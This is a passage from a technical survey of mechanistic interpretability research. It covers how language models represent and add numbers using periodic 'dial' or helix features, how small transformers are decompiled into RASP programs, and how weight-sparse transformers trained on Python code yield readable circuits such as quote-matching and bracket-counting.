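A rival account comes from much smaller networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace this account to 2022, when Liu and others found that such networks generalise once they represent numbers as points on a circle. In 2023, Nanda and others described how these networks add by turning around the circle, a method now known as the Clock.

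*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the method with the sum 55 + 71 on a circle of 113 positions. Turning 55 steps and then 71 makes 126, which is one full circle and 13 steps more, so the answer is 13. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by how closely it matches the final position. With several circles, the score has the form

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

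where each $k$ stands for a circle on which one step turns $k$ times as far. A single circle gives a blurred result. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With $k = 30$, one step is a turn of about 96°, and the neighbours score about −0.10. Only the right answer gets the full score on every circle, so adding the circles together makes it stand out.

Even these small networks don't all add in the same way. Zhong and others found in 2023 that some use a method they called the Pizza. But the periodic pattern is well established. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the inputs to the MLP units of a small transformer almost exactly match the predicted form, a sum of two cosines, one for each number.

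Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that large language models also add by rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, the model represents a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a),$$

where $B(a)$ is a list of nine values and $C$ is a matrix that places them in the residual stream. The first value is $a$ itself. The others are $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$, and each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with $T$ marks. The numbers 26 and 36 have the same position on the ten-mark dial but different ones on the hundred-mark dial. To add 18 and 27, the model would turn each dial by 18 marks and then by 27. The hand on the ten-mark dial ends at 5, and the one on the hundred-mark dial ends at 45. Because the list also includes $a$ itself, the numbers lie on a kind of spiral, or helix.

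To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activity for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Patching in only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical summary of the same size, not based on dials, raised it by 6.13. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the logit by 5.16 and the statistical summary raised it by 6.65.

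In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, 1% of the total. With these fits in place of the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. They didn't find out how the MLP layers turn two helices into a third. Their best guess is the identity

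$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

which requires multiplying values that depend on different numbers.

To add using only the straight-line part of the helix, without the dials, the model would need a very precise line to separate neighbouring numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations and added numbers along it. The line matched the representations almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but for answers below 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were correct, compared with more than 80% for the model itself.

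### One computation described at two levels

The rules and the dials conflict less than they appear to, because a rule can describe a position on a dial. "The answer ends in 8" is a position on the ten-mark dial, and "the answer is even" is one on the two-mark dial. A range such as 150 to 180 is a rough position on a larger dial or along the line. If a neuron responds to one part of a dial, a plot of its activity will look as if the neuron follows a rule about remainders or ranges.

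GPT-J's mistakes fit both descriptions. Of its wrong numerical answers to sums, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the way later layers read the dials, since numbers ten apart look alike on three of the four. They ruled out a failure to carry, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that need a carry. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes whenever its last-digit rules worked and its range rules were too weak.

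*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that both descriptions can apply to the same neurons. When Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "what month is six months after August?", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant activity from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The activity also differed between sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September.

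The MLP in layer 18 combines the two numbers. Just before it, one can change the month or the number of months separately. Just after it, changing them separately no longer works cleanly, but one can change the result. Feucht and colleagues found 28 of this layer's neurons, about 0.2%, whose outputs point mainly towards the directions that hold the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

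Each of the 28 neurons follows a simple rule. For instance, neuron 8887 multiplies two signals. When the question is about hours, one signal is active if the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is active if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Llama's gated MLP units can do this because each multiplies two weighted sums, which GPT-J's units can't do. Kantamneni and Tegmark's identity requires this kind of product.

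The 28 neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with the same period. Each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the right place on its dial. Two neurons handle the period-2 dial, one for even answers and one for odd. Without these two neurons, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

At least in this layer, the neurons follow partial rules that together perform a rotation. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent heuristics, but the outputs of the neurons in layer 18 are related, because they fit together on shared dials. Their list of heuristics also contains rules that the dials don't cover, such as remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, none of which corresponds to a dial with 2, 5, 10 or 100 marks. Some neurons presumably respond to these remainders,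 because the team left out divisors that no neuron matched.

One test would be to replace the important neurons first with their named rules and then with their fitted waves, and compare the model's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% is for waves in GPT-J, and there is no matching figure for rules. Another test would be to keep only the dials and measure how much of the model's control over the answer remains. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond the Readout*. They searched for a small set of directions in which swapping activity between two prompts also swaps the answers, then used only the 11 directions most like dials. These recovered 84% of the effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that reads both text and images.

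A model can also represent numbers with periodic patterns without using those patterns to add. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, a probe could read the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the language models it examined represent numbers with periodic patterns, but that only some training conditions make those patterns easy to use. In models trained from scratch on sums with single-token answers, several methods work, and which representation appears depends partly on chance.

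A model may use more than one method at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one approximate and one precise. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise concludes that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

### The same neurons for digits, words and code

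If the rules are about numbers, they should work however a problem is written. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, as word problems and as Python code, and ranked the neurons in each format by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In Llama3-8B, removing the shared neurons seriously damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

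Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

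The repairs reveal less about the failures than that suggests. These neurons produce the answer, so their activity in a successful run already carries the right answer. Copying that activity into a failed run would help no matter where the run had gone wrong, even if an attention head had brought the wrong number to the last position. The result does show that the neurons' activity has the same effect on the output in each format.

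The rules are less stable across formats than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). Most of the rest kept some kinds and gained or lost others. For any two formats, 75% of the kinds of rule that a neuron matched in at least one were matched in both. A rule written from plain arithmetic is therefore a fair but often incomplete guide to the same neuron's behaviour in a word problem.

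### Models that write one digit at a time

Llama 3 treats each number up to 999 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one step. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that splits numbers into digits might work differently, because the methods people learn at school also depend on separate digits. Such a model has to write the 1 of 158 first, although that digit may depend on the columns to its right.

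Some of these models do keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies language models that add several numbers and write the total digit by digit. The models' internal states cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster by the carry from the column to the right. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication also represents the carry explicitly if spaces separate the digits. According to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics in large models, whose training data never required systematic carrying.

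Gemma4-12B-it writes its answers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it represents more of the number than it needs for the next digit. They split the directions that control its answer into 9 that affect which digit comes next and 13 that have almost no immediate effect. Then they took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the activity in those 13 directions. The model still wrote the shared first digit, and in 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the other number.

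## Small transformers translated into short programs

Nikankin and colleagues could list the rules that apply to a subtraction, but they couldn't write a procedure to do the subtraction in the model's place. Researchers can now sometimes write such a procedure, as a program of a few lines, for much smaller transformers that are each trained on a single task. The program applies to inputs of any length the model accepts, whereas a circuit traced on one prompt usually describes only prompts of that length and form.

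### The language RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two lists: the input tokens and their positions, numbered from 0. Each step turns existing lists into a new list of the same length.

A program moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "the tokens are the same". Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. Other operations, which correspond to an MLP layer, change the value at each position separately, for example by adding 1 or checking whether the value is above a threshold.

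To reverse the word "hey", a program has each position select the one equally far from the other end, so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0. It then aggregates the letters, which means that each position takes the average of what it selected. Each position selected only one letter, so the result is "yeh". If each position instead selects all earlier positions, aggregating the numbers 1, 2 and 3 gives 0, 1 and 1.5. The first position has nothing to average and gets 0, the second averages only the 1, and the third averages 1 and 2.

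RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A select step that needs the result of an earlier aggregate step has to run in a later layer, so the longest chain of such steps determines how many layers the program needs.

### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP also helps predict when a transformer will work on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained a transformer to count from one number to another, so that it continues "2 5" with "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100. The same short program can do this task at every length by reading the last number written, writing the next one and stopping at the upper limit.

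Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training inputs. They called it "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts a model's behaviour without claiming that the model's weights resemble the program.

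Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a mathematical theory of when this happens in transformers with absolute positions, which learn a separate vector for each position in the input. Much of the later theory uses C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting how often a condition holds. According to a theorem restated in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a C-RASP program of depth $k$ can define a language exactly when a transformer with $k$ layers and limited numerical precision can recognise it.

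*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) supports these predictions with experiments on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Transformers generalised reliably on the languages that C-RASP can express, but on the others their accuracy fell rapidly once inputs were longer than those in training.

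The theory is less informative about any particular training run. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the theory's guarantees assume an idealised form of learning, in which a series of transformers is trained on longer and longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can give the required training length for every C-RASP task.

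Even a perfect prediction would not show whether the trained model runs the short program or reaches the same answers in another way. To find out, researchers have to extract the program from the weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this problem by training modified transformers designed to be convertible into programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work by other researchers who recovered programs from transformers compiled from known programs. Extracting a program from an ordinary trained transformer is harder because nobody has arranged its weights to be readable.

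### Rewriting the whole transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from ordinary small transformers of the GPT-2 type. They first rewrite each one in a dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". In D-RASP, select gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. For the current position $i$ and an earlier position $s$, the score is

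$$\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^{\top} A\, k(s),$$

where $q$ and $k$ are two of the program's variables and the matrix $A$ states which values of $q$ go with which values of $k$. Aggregate adds up the scores from all the select lines that belong to a head, converts the totals into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average. Another operation, project, converts a variable into logits.

The translation stores each contribution to the residual stream as a separate variable. Before the first layer, the stream at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the program starts with two variables. An attention score multiplies two of these sums, so it splits into four select lines: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The head then averages the tokens and the positions separately, which adds two variables, and the MLP layer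 adds a fifth. Each of the five can affect the logits directly, so it needs a project line. With a final line that adds up the logits, a transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

In deeper models, the program needs a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. Suppose each layer has four heads. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. When possible, the team also splits each MLP layer into one operation per variable, which doubles the number again. The count rises tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it can read, so the four heads in the fourth layer alone need $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, which is far too long to read. Like the exact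 decision trees for ReLU networks, it grows exponentially with depth.

The rewriting is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, the rescaling step that each layer applies to its input. This step subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their spread. The spread depends on all the contributions at once, so the program can't process them separately. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore assume that fixed constants can take the place of the changing spread:

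$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta
\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;
(x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

If the two sides are equal, the program computes exactly what the transformer does. In practice, the team looks for constants $\gamma'$ that keep the output as close as possible to the original, then checks how often the program and the transformer still agree. They support the assumption with work by Baroni and others, who fine-tuned language models to run with fixed constants and lost little performance. But fine-tuning changes a model, so this doesn't show that a model meets the assumption before it is fine-tuned.

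### Pruning lines and naming operations

The next step removes everything that the output doesn't depend on. Each connection gets a gate, and an automatic process tries to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the model's. Closing a gate usually replaces a signal with a constant, chosen to change those probabilities as little as possible. The process prunes whole heads and MLP layers first, then paths through them, and finally single select lines, so the team never has to write out all 16 million lines.

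A stronger penalty on length gives a shorter but less accurate program. The team tries various penalties and keeps the shortest program that agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. The two agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position where the model has to answer, so one different letter in a long copied string counts as a disagreement.

The team then compares the remaining matrices and MLP operations with a library of simple named ones. A select matrix with large values only on its diagonal is named "k==q", which means the two values must be the same. If the large values lie one place off the diagonal, the name is "k==q-1", which can mean "the position just before this one". Named MLP operations include leaving a variable unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. The program uses a named operation if agreement stays high enough. If no name fits a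 matrix, the team pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, these steps reduce the program to three lines. It averages the tokens, uses each letter's share as its logit, and predicts the letter with the highest logit. In "banana", half the letters are "a", so the program predicts "a". The team got the same three lines from the four-layer model described above and from a one-layer model whose full program had only 56 lines.

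The program for sorting has two parts that match no named operation, a learned select matrix and an MLP operation. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model has to write 4, 9, 10 and 15. After it writes 4, the matrix gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than 4, in this case 9. The MLP operation then keeps the number with the most weight. After 15 there is no larger number, so the weights spread out and the same operation produces the end marker. The team worked this out from a picture of the matrix and the operation's outputs on sample inputs.

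### Copying and the induction head

In the copying task, no token appears twice in the string to be copied. The trained model has two layers with one head each. For the string "grip", the model receives a start marker, the four letters and a separator, then writes the letters again one by one. To illustrate how the program works, the table shows what each position holds after the model has written "gr".

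| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | g | r | i | p | separator | g | r |
| Stored previous token | – | start | g | r | i | p | separator | g |

The first select line has the condition "k==q-1", so each position selects the one before it. Aggregate then copies the token from there, which gives the bottom row of the table. The second layer selects positions whose stored previous token matches the current token. The current token is "r", and position 3 has "r" stored as its previous token, so the program writes the token at position 3, which is "i". At the next step the current token is "i", so the program writes "p" from position 4.

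At the separator, the program uses a different rule to fetch the first letter. After the final "p", no letter gets a high score, so a built-in preference for the end marker stops the copying.

The two heads form the same kind of chain as in the earlier A B C A B example. A single layer wouldn't be enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the two positions that have to be matched share no information at first. Here, position 3 initially holds only "i", so a search for "r" can't find it until the first layer has copied "r" there.

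The head that does the second search is an induction head, the standard example of attention heads combining across layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported such heads in a 2021 paper on two-layer models made only of attention heads. Their 2022 paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, presents evidence that induction heads also matter in large models, where they help with in-context learning, the ability to use patterns in the prompt without further training. Researchers found those heads by studying attention patterns, while Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' method recovered the same mechanism automatically.

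The program fails if a token repeats. In "noon", two positions store "o" as the previous token, one holding "o" and the other "n", so the program can't determine which to write. The team also trained a model on strings like "noon", in which letters can repeat but pairs of neighbouring letters can't. They extracted one program from step 3,300 of its training and another from the final model.

At each position, the program from step 3,300 stores the previous two tokens. It then adds two scores, one for matching the current token and one for matching the token before it, so only a position that matches both gets the highest total. As with the arithmetic rules, adding works almost like a logical AND. In the final model, an MLP operation joins three tokens into one variable, and a single select line matches these variables. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model's mechanism kept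 changing after its performance had stopped improving.

### Brackets nested up to four deep

The bracket program combines averaging with thresholds. Its task is to read a string of brackets and list all the symbols that could come next. Each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one, and no more than four brackets may be open at once. The string can end only when every bracket is closed. The trained model has one layer, and its program has four lines.

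The first line averages all the tokens so far, including the start marker, which gives the share of each kind. Shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are open, because a share of one half could mean 2 brackets out of 4 or 50 out of 100. But the start marker appears exactly once, so its share provides a scale:

$$\text{open brackets} = \frac{\text{share of "("} - \text{share of ")"}}{\text{share of start marker}}.$$

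| String so far | Start marker | "(" | ")" | Open brackets | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "(" or the end |
| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | ")" |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | "(" or the end |

The second line of the program is an MLP operation that turns the three shares into a score for each symbol. It allows "(" when fewer than four brackets are open, ")" when at least one is open, and the end when none are. The remaining lines pass these scores to the output. The program works without checking the order of the brackets because the team used only valid strings, in which no bracket closes before it opens.

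No named operation matched this MLP step, so Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found the three thresholds by examining its output on sample inputs. The step has to be precise in long strings, because at 150 tokens one extra bracket changes the difference between the shares by less than 0.01. The program still agrees with the model on 99% of inputs.

The model for brackets nested up to 12 deep translates into a less tidy program of 14 lines. One of its MLP operations wrongly lowers the score for "(" when a single bracket is open, and another corrects this by raising the score by more. Othello-GPT makes similar corrections, although here both operations come from the same MLP layer.

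### Which models became short programs

The team trained models with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many training settings and kept the model that did best on long inputs. They counted a model as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Number of tasks | Short program found |
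|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks are counting, sorting, three kinds of copying, and three versions of finding the most frequent symbol. The three failures are copying strings with repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and computing parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s). The formal languages are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as the bracket strings.

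The failed tasks are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. The addition model got only 50% of inputs right even at the lengths it was trained on, so it had no reliable method to extract. The parity model got 93.9% right. It is better to compare models that all learned the same task on short inputs. One four-layer model copied strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly but got none right beyond 100, and the team could not extract a short program from it. They could extract one from a two-layer model that still copied 99% of the longest strings correctly. They found the same contrast for counting, for copying backwards, for copying strings with unique pairs, and for finding the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings.

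The link between programs and generalisation is looser across repeated training runs. The team trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, each from a different random starting point. For copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. For copying backwards, eight generalised and nine could be decompiled. For the task with three interleaved strings, none generalised but two could be decompiled. Different starting points still often led to the same program, as they did for all ten models trained on the most frequent letter task.

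### What the successes and failures prove

A program that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs may still miss part of the model's behaviour. The sorting program is right on 90% of inputs, while the original model is right on at least 97.8% at every range of lengths tested, so some of the parts that pruning removed must have helped with the remaining cases.

Replacing a program's learned operations with named ones makes it easier to read, but can make it less accurate than the version that passed the test. Agreement with the model fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program and from 92% to 80% for a program for three interleaved strings, though the average stayed at 95%. Named operations could replace only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are still matrices, and the 90% test checks the program but not a person's description of what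 those matrices do.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs define the same functions as C-RASP if they ignore positions, round their numbers and meet a condition on the entries of their matrices. In principle, one could therefore prove facts about some extracted programs for every input. Such a proof would apply to the model only on inputs where the program and the model agree.

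Failed translations are harder to interpret. Of the 14 formal-language models that generalised, five couldn't be translated into programs because fixed constants couldn't replace their layer normalisation. One of these handles brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all gave programs, so this failure probably comes from the particular model or the method rather than the task. Another was for a language that C-RASP can't express, so the theory predicts the failure. That model still scored 100% on the longest inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest this may be because they didn't design a harder test for it.

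Two further experiments suggest that the method doesn't cause every failure. When the team kept the original layer normalisation, most of the failed models still needed many of their connections. The team also took six models that worked almost perfectly up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs, and looked for programs that only had to match them up to that length. They succeeded with three, but for the other three, agreement was close to zero once they had fixed the constants. So a model can lack a program for all lengths and still have one for short inputs, or it can solve short inputs in a way the method can't describe.

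Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reply that they don't expect the method to work on every model. A model may rely on heuristics that no short program captures, and they count a failure to decompile such a model as a scientific finding. They accept that the method can also miss a short program that exists, but call this uncommon, because the assumption about layer normalisation usually holds in models that generalise. But the assumption failed in 5 of the 22 selected models that generalised. Treating failures as findings also makes the method hard to prove wrong. Tests on models compiled from known programs would help, because any failure there would be due to the method.

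Their use of absolute positions is another limit, since most current language models represent positions differently. They reply that the theory is best developed for absolute positions and that many of the extracted programs don't use positions at all. The copying program uses them to find the previous token.

The largest limit is size, as the models have at most four layers and each does one task. In their conference slides, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues say that a large language model as a whole probably can't be translated into a short program, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main reason is induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights could predict patterns in artificial sequences, but fell to chance when the researchers removed their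 induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are therefore necessary for the task in the smaller models, but the experiment doesn't show that they follow the copying program exactly. They also may not explain in-context learning in general. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with another kind of head that researchers have proposed as an explanation.

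## A code model with few connections, whose circuits can be read in full

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues studied small transformers that had already been trained and tried to shorten what they found. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the training, forcing almost all of the weights to be zero while the transformers learned to predict Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team could then trace the circuits behind a few of a model's abilities from input to answer, weight by weight. From one of these circuits, which counts brackets, they predicted a mistake that they then found in the full model.

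### Training with most weights at zero

Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero and every unit reads every number, or channel, in the residual stream. A unit can therefore pick up traces of many unrelated concepts. In most of Gao's models the stream has 2,048 channels. If each unit can read only a few of them, spreading one concept over many channels becomes wasteful, and training favours keeping each concept in a few.

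Training starts with all the weights in use. After every step, a program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks to the target over the first half of training. The team also lets only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens based only on the current token. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens often follow one another.

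*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same project, explains that zero weights are attractive mainly because researchers can be certain that only a few parts interact, without weak side effects between unrelated ones. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but prediction worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and prediction better.

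### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote.

The circuits consist of very small parts. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

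For each task, a program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. It fixes every other node at its average activity over the training data, and it has to make the same choice of nodes for all prompts and positions. The target is a task loss of 0.15, where

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \ln p(\text{right token}).$$

A model would score 0.15 if it always gave the right token a probability of 86%, and 0.69 if it split its probability evenly between the two options.

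The team compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. When the team removed only a circuit's nodes, the model did much worse at the task.

It matters that these circuits have few edges. Arora and colleagues found that dense models can also have circuits with few neurons, but each of those neurons has thousands of connections, so there can still be a great many weights to read.

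Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In each layer of their model, which writes children's stories, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at once. They looked for circuits that give the model's next word at least 95% of its usual probability. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. However, each of these circuits explains only one prediction, while Gao's have to work for a whole task.

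### Closing a string with the right quote

Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. One, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it.

In the unfinished code `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quote form one token. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to that token. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates which kind was used.

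At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 attends to a token where the detector is active and copies the quote type from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote. Neither neuron would be enough alone, because the detector determines where the head attends and the classifier determines what it copies.

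In this account, the head's query, the signal that determines which tokens it attends to, is the same at every position. The team checked this by fixing the query at one value for all training text. This raised the model's general loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have worked out this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. Some of its nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. In all kinds of code, one node that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example, and other nodes are less consistent.

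### Counting brackets by averaging

The second task is to close a list. A flat list such as [a, b] ends with one bracket, while a nested list such as [ [a, b], [c, d] ] ends with two, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested.

It does this in three steps. First, each open bracket activates three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into one open-bracket detector. Second, the same head averages the detector over the text so far, giving nearly equal weight to every token, and writes the average to channel 1249, which the team interprets as the depth of the list.

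Third, a head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes or no. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token scores high enough. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $c$ is the constant, then

$$\text{attention to the text} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{c} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The scores grow with the depth. The text gets about 1% of the attention when the sum is a hundredth of $e^c$, and about 99% when it is a hundred times $e^c$. Because the scores are exponents, adding 9.2 to each is enough to go from about 1% to about 99%. Above the threshold, the head writes a signal that makes two closing brackets more likely.

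The weak point is the average, because it depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If the detector is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, $b$ open brackets in $n$ tokens give an average of $b/n$. Two open brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The table shows the effect with an invented threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Right answer |
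|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | One |

Someone who checked the rules one at a time might miss the mistake, which appears only when we follow the numbers from one rule to the next. The detector recognises open brackets, the head averages correctly, and the threshold separates flat lists from nested ones at ordinary lengths. The bracket program extracted from a small transformer avoids the mistake by dividing by the start marker's share of the text, which shrinks at the same rate.

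Gao and colleagues tested the prediction about long lists on the unpruned model. As the lists grew longer, the model began to close nested lists with a single bracket, and the errors followed the falling activity of channel 1249. They also put an unmatched bracket in a comment, which made the model end a flat list with two brackets. These are better tests of the account than the task loss, because nobody had used such inputs to find the circuit.

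Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests that sparse training doesn't cause the weakness. The dense models may also be averaging, but the shared mistake doesn't prove it, since other ways of counting could become less reliable in longer texts.

The account leaves out more than its diagram of 7 nodes and 4 edges suggests. The team manually removed some attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, then strengthened two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They argue that the layer 3 channels only amplify the depth signal from layer 2. Removing the layer 3 signal raised general loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled version of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007. Amplification therefore explains most, but not all, of what layer 3 adds to that channel. The six channels in the account have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and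 the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that tracing this circuit without a chosen task would be difficult.

### Tracking a variable's type

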